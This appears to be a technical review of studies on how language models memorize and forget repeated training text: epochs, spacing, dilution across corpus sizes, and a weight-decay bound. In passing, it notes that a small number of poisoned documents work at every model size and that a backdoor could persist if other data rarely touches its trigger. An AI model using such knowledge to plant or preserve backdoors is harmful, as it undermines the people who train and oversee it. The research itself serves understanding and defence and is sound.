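Fine-tuning can benefit from far more repetition than pretraining. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained three models on long worked solutions. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200 and varied only how many different solutions those updates covered. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a test of graduate-level science.

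| Epochs | Different solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where the models predicted nearly every token of the training solutions correctly. After that it stayed level for Olmo3-7B and fell for both Qwen models. Loss on unseen solutions kept rising while accuracy improved, so in this setting a rising validation loss was a poor signal to stop training.

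Much of the gain probably comes from learning the form of a solution. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch and 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. The comparison also can't separate the effect of seeing each solution more often from the effect of its larger share of the training set, because cutting the set from 51,200 solutions to 400 multiplies both by 128. Kopiczko and colleagues regard the cause of the gain as an open problem.

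### Timing repeats by what the model has forgotten

If repeating a text is less useful while the model still remembers it, a developer could wait to repeat it until the model has mostly forgotten it. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method based on this idea, called memorization-guided data reuse.

It monitors a loss gap that shrinks as training continues. In principle, the developer could record the loss on each text when it first appears and measure it again after more training, but this takes a lot of compute. Zuo and colleagues instead took saved versions of a model and compared each one's loss on unseen text with its loss on text from earlier in its training. For a model with 100 million parameters, the gap was largest for text the model had seen 0.15 billion tokens earlier, and it mostly vanished somewhere between 1 and 5 billion tokens after the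 model saw the text. The gap shrank in the same way at every stage of training from 20 to 500 billion tokens, but the learning rate was constant, which is unusual in practice.

This gap determines how long an epoch should be. The developer keeps the texts in the same order every time, so each one returns after exactly one epoch's worth of tokens. The epoch should be at least as long as the memorization window, which is either the time the model takes to forget or the amount of training after which benchmark scores start to fall, whichever is shorter. If the valuable dataset is too small, the developer mixes in other text to lengthen the epoch. The developer ends training at the number of epochs where benchmark scores peak.

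Zuo and colleagues tried this with 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics and varying amounts of web text. When each epoch had 0.85 billion tokens in total, accuracy on mathematics problems peaked after about 30 epochs. With 0.95 billion it peaked after about 125, and with 1.6 billion after about 175. Doubling the epoch again to 3.2 billion brought no further benefit. Adding web text thus greatly increased the number of times the model could usefully repeat the same text.

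Spacing probably explains only part of the result. Lengthening the epoch from 0.85 to 0.95 billion tokens increases the interval by only 12%, but it raises the proportion of web text from 6% to 16%. Training on mathematics alone, in epochs of 0.8 billion tokens, did far worse than training on the mixture with 6% web text, though the spacing was almost the same. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their design mixes the effects of spacing and web text. They set the epoch lengths by hand and leave an automatic scheduler to future work. *When to Review* (2026) describes a scheduler for continued pretraining that measures how well the model predicts each text just before training on it again, and uses that measurement to schedule the next review.

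### Average loss and extractable text

Held-out loss is a poor measure of what a model can reproduce from its training data, because it is computed only on text excluded from training. Even the average training loss barely changes when a model memorizes a few documents. If the loss on one document among a million equally long ones falls from 3 nats per token to zero, the average falls by 0.000003 nats per token.

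Repeating a whole dataset can make a model recite more of it, even though the number of copies of each text in the dataset stays the same. *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that the longest passage a model trained on Japanese newspaper articles could reproduce exactly grew from 25 characters after one epoch to 48 after 15. More epochs affect some texts much more than others. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) scores each news article by how much better a model predicts it when it is in the training data. As the number of epochs increased, 85% of articles never scored above 0.2, but the tail of strongly memorized articles grew longer.

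During fine-tuning, a model can begin memorizing individual examples before its average loss shows a problem. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) trained models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples. Verbatim memorization rose sharply in the first few epochs, often while held-out loss was still improving. A model saved at its lowest held-out loss may therefore already reproduce private data. Partial matches were a better warning sign, because examples that the model was about to memorize usually already shared more short runs of tokens with its output.

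*Position* (2025) argues that recitation of pretraining text with fewer than four exposures poses no significant risk. That may be right for a one-epoch run, but four epochs give every text at least four exposures, and a text with 25 copies gets 100. If epochs worked exactly like copies, the log-linear trend that Carlini and colleagues found for duplicates would predict more extraction from a four-epoch run, even though its held-out loss is nearly unchanged.

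### Comparisons at equal counts

Chai and Xiong's experiment on the order of training data comes closest to testing whether another epoch has the same effect as another copy. They trained models with 59 to 511 million parameters on a billion unique tokens and kept the number of exposures equal. Some runs made successive passes over the whole dataset, while others repeated each block of data several times before moving to the next. Repeating blocks consecutively raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte (roughly 1.3 nats per token if a token averages four bytes). Reshuffling the blocks within each epoch changed it by less than 0.01.

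Consecutive repetition also nearly eliminated the loss gap between training text and unseen text. So at equal exposures, closely bunched repeats left less memorization by the end of training, at least on average. But back-to-back repeats of a block are an extreme case. Scattered copies of a press release are much further apart, and the text around them is mostly new.

Changing a text's share of each batch can also change what the model learns from it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave invented documents 5% of each batch on average and found a period in which models improved on related unseen documents before they overfitted. In trials with shares of 50% and 100%, this period disappeared and the models only memorized. The higher shares also brought the repeats closer together, so the trials don't show which change was responsible.

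None of these studies compares epochs with scattered copies at the same number of exposures and then tests whether the model can recite the text. To do so, one model could train for a single epoch on 100 billion tokens containing ten copies of each test passage, and another for ten epochs on a tenth of that text with one copy of each. The two runs would match in exposures, the passages' share of the training text and the number of updates. They would differ only in the spacing of the exposures and the repetition of the surrounding text. One reason to expect different results is that, in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the surrounding text reduced what the models stored only when it was varied rather than repetitive.

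## How does a model forget what it rarely sees?

The spacing of repeats matters because a model forgets part of what it learned from a text before seeing it again. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked both learning and forgetting at each training update. They had GPT-4 write 120 descriptions of invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the training data as they continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They resumed from saved checkpoints and kept the original data order, so the models otherwise trained as usual.

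The researchers showed the model 40 descriptions once each. They showed it another 40 ten times each, word for word, at intervals of 100 updates, and the last 40 ten times each, with different wording each time. They then continued training on ordinary text for another 1,500 updates. For each description, they had 15 test sentences with the final phrase missing. Five came straight from the description, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine facts from several sentences. The score was the log probability the model gave to the missing phrase.

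### One exposure and ten

When a description appears once in training, the log probability of its missing phrases rises sharply over several updates, because the optimizer (the procedure that calculates the parameter changes) blends each new gradient with a running average of earlier ones. Chang and colleagues therefore defined the peak as the highest value in the 50 updates after each exposure. They call an exposure's *effectivity* the rise from just before it to this peak. Updates on other text then push the log probability back down.

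*Retainability* is the fraction of the gain that remains *t* updates after the peak:

*R*(*t*) = (*ℓ*(*t*) − *ℓ*(before)) / (*ℓ*(peak) − *ℓ*(before))

Here *ℓ* is the log probability of the missing phrase. Suppose it is −12.0 before the exposure, −10.5 at the peak and −11.1 a hundred updates later. The effectivity is 1.5, and the retainability is 0.9/1.5, or 60%. With several exposures, "before" refers to the first exposure and "peak" to the last.

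When the model saw a description every 100 updates, each gain started from what was left of the earlier ones, so the log probability rose in a sawtooth pattern. The first exposure gave the largest gain, and the later ones gave roughly equal gains. Exact copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, even on reworded test sentences. But more of the gain from exact copies then faded, and by update 2,000 the two groups had improved by similar amounts.

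Banaei and colleagues found similarly steady accumulation throughout OLMo 2's mid-training. At the end, scientific papers that had appeared 32 times had a loss gap of 0.726 nats per token, about 31 times the gap for papers that had appeared once. Between 1 and 32 copies, the gap grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

Effectivity was higher in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo than in the smaller one, but it was no higher after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that models do get better at memorizing as training goes on. Sequences introduced later in training needed fewer presentations before a model could reproduce them with 90% accuracy, and the largest one-layer models eventually needed only one. The first result measures gains in log probability and the second counts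 presentations, but together they leave open whether a model learns more from a late exposure than from an early one.

### The rate of forgetting

Chang and colleagues found that retainability falls in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates since the peak:

*R*(*t*₂) − *R*(*t*₁) ≈ −*a* × log(*t*₂/*t*₁)

The decay constant *a* measures how fast the model forgets. Under this law, the model loses as much between updates 100 and 1,000 as between updates 10 and 100. The researchers call it a power law, but a straight line on this kind of plot represents a logarithmic decline. For the 7-billion-parameter model at its middle checkpoint (500 billion tokens), *a* was 0.25 for exact copies and 0.21 for paraphrases, measured on sentences taken directly from the descriptions.

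The meaning of these constants depends on the base of the logarithm, which Chang and colleagues don't state, but their other numbers only make sense in base 10. For exact copies at the middle checkpoint, they report that the fitted line reaches zero at a log(tokens) of 11.02. With natural logarithms that would be 61,000 tokens, which is less than a single batch of 4.2 million. In base 10 it is 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 updates. One update after the peak, the base-10 line has a value of about 1.1, close to the 1.0 it should have.

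The decay constant is the share of the peak gain lost with each tenfold increase in time. For exact copies, retainability (the share of the peak gain that remains) after *t* updates is about 0.25 × log10(25,000/*t*), which gives 60% after 100 updates, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. For paraphrases, the figures are 58%, 37% and 16%, and the fitted line reaches zero after about 56,000 updates.

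The table gives the constants for other models and settings, all for sentences taken straight from the descriptions. The last two columns convert the fitted zero points into tokens.

| Model and checkpoint | *a*, exact copies | *a*, paraphrases | Zero point, exact copies | Zero point, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, early | 0.26 | 0.20 | 102 billion | 219 billion |
| 7B, middle | 0.25 | 0.21 | 105 billion | 234 billion |
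| 7B, late | 0.20 | 0.18 | 389 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 1B, middle | 0.24 | 0.26 | 40 billion | 13 billion |
| 1B, late | 0.24 | 0.22 | 60 billion | 54 billion |
| 7B, middle, small batch | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.8 billion | 2.8 billion |

The 7-billion-parameter model forgot more slowly at the late checkpoint because its learning rate was lower by then. When Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, the late one no longer forgot more slowly than the others. Models generally forgot exact copies faster than paraphrases, but the smaller model at its middle checkpoint forgot paraphrases slightly faster.

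The small-batch run used 128 sequences per update instead of 2,048, and the model lost all its exact copies in 37 times fewer tokens. But smaller batches also meant 16 times as many updates on the same amount of text. Measured in updates, the time fell only from about 25,000 to about 11,000. The researchers also reset the optimizer's running averages for this run, so the difference may not be due to batch size alone.

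### The learnability threshold

If a model loses everything it gained from seeing a fact within some interval, it has to start from scratch each time it sees a fact that recurs less often than that. Chang and colleagues call this interval the learnability threshold and propose it as a reason language models know so little about obscure subjects. However long training lasts, the model never assigns an obscure fact enough probability to state it.

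If every exposure adds the same gain, and each gain fades separately along the line for exact copies, a fact that recurs every 1,000 updates retains the equivalent of 2.4 fresh exposures just before it next appears. A fact that recurs every 10,000 updates retains 0.12, and one that recurs every 30,000 updates retains nothing. These totals stop growing after about 25,000 updates, because old gains disappear as fast as new ones arrive. Under these assumptions, training beyond that point doesn't strengthen even common facts, because their strength depends on how often they recur.

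Other forms of forgetting don't give a sharp cutoff. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) simulates 10,000 separate memories that shrink by 1.5% every 32 updates, while random reinforcement rebuilds some far more often than others. With those settings, a memory reinforced about once every 430 updates averages half of its full strength, and one reinforced a tenth as often averages about 9%. Average strength falls smoothly as reinforcement becomes rarer and never reaches zero. The simulation separates retained memories from lost ones only by applying a threshold, counting a memory as retained if it has more than 1% of the strength of the strongest one.

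The learnability threshold is an extrapolation. Chang and colleagues followed their models for about 1,500 updates after the last exposure, when, by their fit, about 30% of the gain from exact copies remained. The fitted line reaches zero about 17 times further out. A logarithmic line has to cross zero eventually, but a curve that levels off could look much the same over the first 1,500 updates. The researchers warn that the true threshold may differ from the fitted zero point and probably varies between kinds of facts. They did not test whether the models could state the facts in generated text.

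### How complete is forgetting?

Banaei and colleagues' run allows a longer test of the law because they measured the loss gap every 1,000 updates. After a single exposure, the gap was 68% of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Their first measurement came an average of 495 updates after the exposure, so the true peak was higher. Chang and colleagues' line for exact copies, rescaled to start at 495 updates, gives 72%, 41% and 15% at the midpoints of these ranges.

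The agreement is close, considering that the model and texts are different and the period is about ten times as long. Some of it may be luck, since the batches were half the size and the learning rate was falling towards zero. The last measurement is a little above the line, perhaps because forgetting slows down more than the law predicts, or because the falling learning rate slowed it.

There is also evidence that forgetting levels off. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models for many epochs on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text, inserted some held-out text once, and tracked the share of that text's tokens for which the model's top guess was right. The share fell quickly at first and then ever more slowly, towards a level they call the forgetting baseline, which was higher for larger models.

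This doesn't refute a threshold, because a model can predict many words of a Wikipedia article it never trained on, and larger models predict more of them. At least part of the floor must therefore come from ordinary skill at prediction. Tirumala and colleagues also found that perplexity on the inserted text could keep rising after the share of correct predictions had levelled off, so the probability the model assigned to the right words was still falling. A measure based on log probability, like Chang and colleagues', would have shown forgetting continue. Better evidence of a lasting trace is that several insertions in a row raised the floor by about a percentage point. Spacing the insertions out made almost no difference.

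Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, counted an example as forgotten when an attacker could no longer detect that the model had trained on it. They put between 1 and 100 copies of each canary, made of random tokens, into a single training batch of a language model with 110 million parameters. The canaries were only weakly memorized to begin with, reaching a rank score of about 2, where chance is 1, and they fell back to chance within 10,000 updates.

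A speech recognition model trained on 20 copies of each canary for 50,000 updates had a memorization score of 14.0. The score fell to 5.6 over the next 10,000 updates, which made the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 updates it was about 2, still slightly above the score for canaries the model had never trained on. In every kind of model tested, examples with more copies were memorized better at first and took longer to fade.

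Jagielski and colleagues also showed that a learning algorithm doesn't always forget. They constructed data for k-means, a method that sorts points into groups, in which a single outlier determines which of two groupings the algorithm produces, and adding more data never changes the result. But they deliberately made this case extreme, and none of the neural networks they trained in the usual way behaved like it.

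In real pretraining data, no frequency cleanly separates the facts a model retains from those it doesn't. *LMEnt* (2025) compares checkpoints 20,000 updates apart and counts how often each fact appeared in between. Models newly learned about 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times, and forgot about 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. The count may have missed some wordings of a rare fact, and a frequent fact may have conflicted with other text. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a single interval between appearances that separates learnable facts from unlearnable ones.

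Frequent repetition doesn't always keep a model from forgetting a fact. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained for 100 epochs on documents about a set of entities. Its recall of the facts peaked after three to five epochs and then collapsed, although its perplexity never got worse. In the same experiments, recall improved only slightly and briefly for entities that had been rare in the original pretraining data, and the models never learned some of them.

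### A threshold with a different cause

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model recalled facts only when they made up a large enough share of its training data, but forgetting between exposures probably doesn't explain this threshold. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters. When the biographies made up 20% of the training data, the model recalled almost nothing, even after 512 billion tokens and about 3,000 appearances of each biography. Above 30%, recall rose steadily.

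In the long run, each biography appeared about once every 170 million tokens. That interval is much shorter than the 1 to 5 billion tokens over which Zuo and colleagues' slightly larger model lost most of its loss gap.

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity. Storing a biography lowers the loss only when that biography comes up. If it comes up too rarely, a small model reduces its average loss more by using the same capacity for general patterns in web text. In their theory, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/*M*^(*α*+1), where *M* is the size of the model and *α* describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28, and they measured 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that appear about one-fourteenth as often.

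This threshold isn't absolute. As the share of biographies fell, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially, so the model might eventually have learned them, but only in an impractically long run. Both accounts imply that training for longer does little for rare facts, but they suggest different remedies. If forgetting is the cause, bringing exposures closer together should help even when their share of the data stays the same. If capacity is the cause, the model has to be larger, or each fact has to take up a larger share of the data.

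### Forces that strengthen and weaken a memory

A log probability that rises and falls doesn't show which updates are responsible. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, divided the change in a text's loss at each update among its sources, which are the individual training texts in the batch, the running average of earlier gradients, and weight decay. Each source contributes

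−*S* × *M* × cos *θ*

*S* is how sharply the loss on the text responds to changes in the parameters, and *M* is the size of the parameter change the source causes. *θ* is the angle between that change and the direction that would reduce the loss on the text fastest. The source strengthens the memory if the cosine of *θ* is positive and weakens it if the cosine is negative. If the cosine is zero, the parameters change without affecting the memory.

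The researchers applied this to saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models with published training data. They chose 32 texts for each of four groups: memorized texts with more than five copies, memorized texts with up to five, and two groups with the same ranges of copies that the final model could not recite. They then simulated an update at each checkpoint with the chosen texts added to the batch.

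In the model with a billion parameters, training on a memorized text pushed the parameters in a direction that helped that text more than usual. The cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized texts with many copies, about 0.25 for those with few, and about 0.18 for texts the model didn't memorize. The two groups of memorized texts differed more in how all the other training data affected them. For those with many copies, the cosine turned negative early in training and kept falling, so ordinary updates constantly weakened the memory and the copies had to keep restoring it. For those with few copies, the cosine stayed near zero, so other data had little effect on the memory, which would explain how it survived without repetition. A backdoor might be similarly protected if other training text seldom involves its trigger.

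If this is right, how long a memory lasts depends on how much the rest of the data interferes with it, and no single learnability threshold can apply to every text. But Eichin and colleagues chose their texts by whether the final model could recite them, so the memorized texts with few copies were selected for having lasted. Some may also have near-copies that the count missed, as in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment. The calculation also leaves out the running average of earlier gradients, because the public checkpoints don't include it.

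The measurements from the decomposition help predict which texts a model will recite. Ten thousand updates into training, a simple classifier that used a text's current loss predicted with 84.4% accuracy whether the final billion-parameter model would recite the text. Adding the measurements raised the accuracy to 90.6%.

Other data and weight decay both eroded memorization mainly in the model's lower layers, and both effects weakened as models grew from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest models, weight decay slightly favoured the memorized texts on average. This fits the higher floor that Tirumala and colleagues found for larger models and the later zero points of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. However, Jagielski and colleagues found that size had little effect on how fast image classifiers forgot, possibly because even their smallest model was large enough to memorize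 well.

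## Does a larger corpus dilute repeated text?

If training on other text makes a model forget, a fixed number of copies of a text should affect a model less when the corpus is larger. Researchers call this dilution. Experiments with test questions, book passages and biographies show this effect only when the corpus grows faster than the model. When both grow together, a few copies can affect a larger model more, even though they make up a smaller share of its data.

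### Copies, parameters and tokens

Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on up to 40 billion tokens of educational web text. They inserted benchmark questions with their correct answers at random positions in this text. Different groups of questions had 4, 12, 32 or 144 copies (the paper gives the third number as both 32 and 36).

The accuracy gap between inserted and held-out questions is meaningful only if training on one question doesn't help the model answer another, but all the benchmarks contained near-duplicates. One benchmark has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". The researchers used approximate text matching to filter out such pairs, which removed almost nine tenths of one benchmark's questions. As a check, they tested a heavily contaminated model on questions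 it had never seen. It scored 42.2%, compared with 41.9% for a clean model.

They first varied one quantity at a time:

- **Copies:** For a model with 350 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens, the accuracy gap was 11 percentage points at 4 copies, 25 at 12, 44 at 32 and 51 at 144.
- **Parameters:** With 4 copies and the same 7 billion tokens, the gap grew from 5 points for the smallest model to 20 for the largest.
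- **Tokens:** For the smallest model and 12 copies, the gap was 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. At 15 times that amount, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

They then increased parameters and tokens together at the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. The table gives the accuracy gaps in percentage points, calculated from their reported accuracies.

| Parameters | Held-out accuracy | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
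|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 5.9 | 14.7 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 11.0 | 25.2 | 44.5 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 15.6 | 32.1 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 43.3 |

The largest model trained on about 13 times as much text as the smallest, so each question's share of the text was about a thirteenth as large. The gap for questions with four copies still nearly tripled. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents also worked at every model size, even though they made up a smaller share of the larger models' training data.

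The gap for 144 copies fell by 11 points, mostly because accuracy on those questions had almost no room to improve. It was 95% to 97% in every model, while accuracy on the held-out questions rose by ten points. Four copies eliminated 10% of the held-out error rate in the smallest model and 32% in the largest. For 144 copies, this fraction barely changed, from 94% to 90%. The effect of 4 and 12 copies stopped growing between the two largest models, so it's unclear what would happen at larger sizes.

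Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Four copies raised accuracy by about one point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. In the Chinchilla-optimal model of nearly the same size, the increases were 16 and 43 points. The model trained on seven times as much data therefore showed almost none of the effect of four copies, but a little under half the effect of 144. The comparison is rough because the two models also differed in architecture, training text and question format.

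These tests were multiple choice. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether dilution also works when the model has to write out a solution. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text plus up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, using a separate model for each number of copies. At the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters, accuracy stayed near zero up to about 10 copies and jumped to near its maximum at around 100.

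The researchers then trained on up to 16 times as much fresh text. This lowered the loss on the MATH solutions for clean models but raised it for contaminated ones. The extra text began to raise the loss at 32 copies of MATH for the model with 34 million parameters, and at a single copy for the one with 93 million. So dilution also weakens memory of long solutions, at least as measured by loss. However, the doses were very large. A hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens, a fifth of the Chinchilla-optimal amount for the smallest model.

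### The same texts in 100 and 500 billion tokens

To test dilution at a larger scale and on more kinds of text, Wei and colleagues trained the Hubble models, which have 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without the inserted texts. They randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, so the groups differed only by chance in how easy their texts were to predict. They also removed 7,540 corpus documents that overlapped with the inserted texts, since these would have made the copy counts wrong.

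In the larger corpus, memorization grew more slowly with the number of copies on nearly all the tests. This was true of passages, biographies, chats and test questions. The larger corpus was 3.7 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for the bigger model and about 22 times for the smaller one.

Hubble's design suggests that the larger corpus diluted repeated text by giving the model more time to forget it between copies and after the last one, rather than by weakening the effect of each copy when the model trained on it. Both runs used batches of about 2.1 million tokens, so a copy made up the same fraction of its batch in each. The longer run had five times as many updates (238,500 compared with 48,000), so the copies were five times as far apart on average. If a developer instead used the extra text to enlarge the batches, each copy would have less influence on its own update, and the result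 might be different.

Larger models needed fewer copies of a text to memorize it. For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the table shows how well a simple test based on loss distinguished inserted texts from texts left out (0.5 is chance).

| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Test questions, 1B | Test questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
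| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.575 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On book passages, the smaller model needed 64 copies to reach the score the larger one reached with 16. The scores for single copies are hard to distinguish from noise. On the same test, an 8-billion-parameter model that had never trained on the inserted texts scored between 0.489 and 0.522 for the single-copy groups. A more refined test did find a trace of single-copy test questions in the larger model, which scored 0.580, compared with 0.510 for the model that hadn't trained on them.

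With 256 copies of each text, the test was almost perfect even for the smaller model, whose corpus was 22 times the Chinchilla-optimal size. The copies were spread over the whole training run, so the model kept relearning the texts until the end.

### What remains after the last copy

Bordt and colleagues studied forgetting without such reminders by training the model with 124 million parameters on 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data and placing all the copies between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The loss gap peaked at the end of that stretch. After another 2.5 billion tokens it had shrunk considerably, but every group of questions still had an accuracy gap. After 12.5 billion further tokens, or five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, the accuracy gap was gone even for questions with 144 copies.

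The later text had to be new, because the loss gap levelled off above zero when the researchers instead trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Presumably, once a model predicts a text well, further training on that text changes its parameters little, so it retains what it memorized earlier. This could explain part of the forgetting baseline that Tirumala and colleagues found, since they trained for many epochs on a small set of Wikipedia text.

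Larger models may not forget repeated text completely. Bordt and Pawelczyk also concentrated some questions in an early part of their run and found substantial forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of further training. The effect of four copies was also significant, but the effects of the intermediate counts were not. The researchers suspect this odd pattern comes from differences between the groups of questions.

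Bordt and colleagues tested a larger model by resuming OLMo-7B's training from a saved checkpoint. They inserted four whole benchmarks four times each, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 25,000 updates on the usual data, or 13% of the remaining run, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Two benchmarks no longer showed a significant effect, and the other two kept about two points each. The share of the gain that remained, 13%, is close to the 11% that Chang and colleagues' forgetting law gives for a late checkpoint of the same model, although the law applies to log probability rather than accuracy.

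OLMo-1B gained 15 points from the same treatment and lost 96% of them within the first 1% of its remaining training. Its forgetting curve, when stretched by a factor of 5.9 (the ratio of the two models' sizes), nearly matched the curve for OLMo-7B, so the larger model took about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but this fits the other results. Forgetting seems to depend on the number of new tokens per parameter, so a corpus that dilutes a text in a small model may hardly dilute it in a large one.

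### Early, late or evenly spread

Since forgetting takes time, the position of a text in the training run should matter. Wei and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting all the texts into each model's data during a single half or quarter of its run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. In saved checkpoints, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended and then decayed. The model memorized more texts, and more became extractable, when the copies appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

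The first and last quarters can be compared fairly because the copies were equally dense in both. The comparison with evenly spread copies is less clear, because putting all the copies in one quarter made them four times as dense. The stronger memorization could come partly from density rather than recency.

Bordt and colleagues found a different pattern when they sorted their randomly placed questions by average position. Questions centred on the middle of training had the largest accuracy gap, ahead of those centred on the end. They concluded that spreading the copies out helps a model remember them, but copies clustered in the middle would also have a middle average position. The two results may still be compatible. Random placement rarely puts every copy of a question near the end, so the "late" questions here were much less concentrated than the last-quarter texts in Hubble.

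The hint in *Apertus* that earlier passages were better memorized is harder to reconcile with Hubble. It comes from only the 5% of inserted passages that the models memorized most. The passages reproduced most closely were all from canonical works, such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also recur throughout the rest of the corpus. The models therefore kept training on these texts after the deliberate insertions ended, so a passage's position is weak evidence of when the models last trained on it.

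### A bound based on weight decay

It would be useful to estimate how much a large model has forgotten without running an experiment on it. Bordt and colleagues derived such an estimate from AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. At update *t*, AdamW first shrinks all the parameters slightly, which is the weight decay, and then moves them in a direction calculated from the current and recent batches:

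*θ*_t = (1 − *γ*_t *λ*) *θ*_(t−1) − *γ*_t *g*_t

Here *θ*_t stands for the parameters after update *t*, *γ*_t is the learning rate, *λ* is the strength of weight decay and *g*_t is the rescaled gradient. After two updates, starting from *θ*_0, this gives

*θ*_2 = (1 − *γ*_2 *λ*)(1 − *γ*_1 *λ*) *θ*_0 − (1 − *γ*_2 *λ*) *γ*_1 *g*_1 − *γ*_2 *g*_2

The second update has shrunk the contribution of the first by a factor of 1 − *γ*_2 *λ*. Every further update shrinks it again. After *T* updates, the parameters are

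*θ*_T = *w*(0, *T*) *θ*_0 − Σ *w*(*t*, *T*) *γ*_t *g*_t

where the sum runs over all the updates from 1 to *T*, and *w*(*t*, *T*) is the product of the factors (1 − *γ*_i *λ*) for every update *i* after *t*. The researchers call *w* the cumulative weight decay. It is the fraction of an update's direct contribution that is still in the parameters at the end.

Because 1 − *x* is never greater than exp(−*x*), the product has a simple upper limit. If *n* updates follow update *t*, with an average learning rate of *γ*_avg, then

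*w*(*t*, *T*) ≤ exp(−*λ* × *γ*_avg × *n*)

The fraction therefore falls to *ε* or below once *n* reaches ln(1/*ε*) / (*λ* × *γ*_avg). With a weight decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, at most 1% of an update's contribution remains after about 154,000 further updates.

This proof is about parameters. From it, Bordt and colleagues hypothesize that a model forgets a text at least as fast as *w* falls. An early text could in principle have a longer influence, because it affects all the later gradients. To test the hypothesis, they continued training the contaminated 124-million-parameter model with four strengths of weight decay and tracked the questions with 144 copies. Stronger weight decay made the model forget faster, and in all four cases the measured memory stayed below *w*.

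The estimate requires only the learning-rate schedule and the weight decay, so it works even for training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Bordt and colleagues calculate that the updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. Assuming a weight decay of 0.1, they get the same result for the first 10% of Meta's Llama 3 405B training run. They conclude that both models have probably forgotten the text from those early stretches, but did not test this directly.

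### Why models forget faster than the bound

The bound counts only the shrinking of old contributions. Eichin and colleagues' decomposition showed that later gradients also move the parameters, sometimes in ways that make an old text less probable. Bordt and colleagues isolated this second cause of forgetting by turning weight decay off, which keeps *w* at 1 however long training lasts, so the bound allows a model to remember everything. The model still forgot a great deal, though more slowly than with weight decay, and a significant accuracy gap remained for texts with 144 copies after five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of further training.

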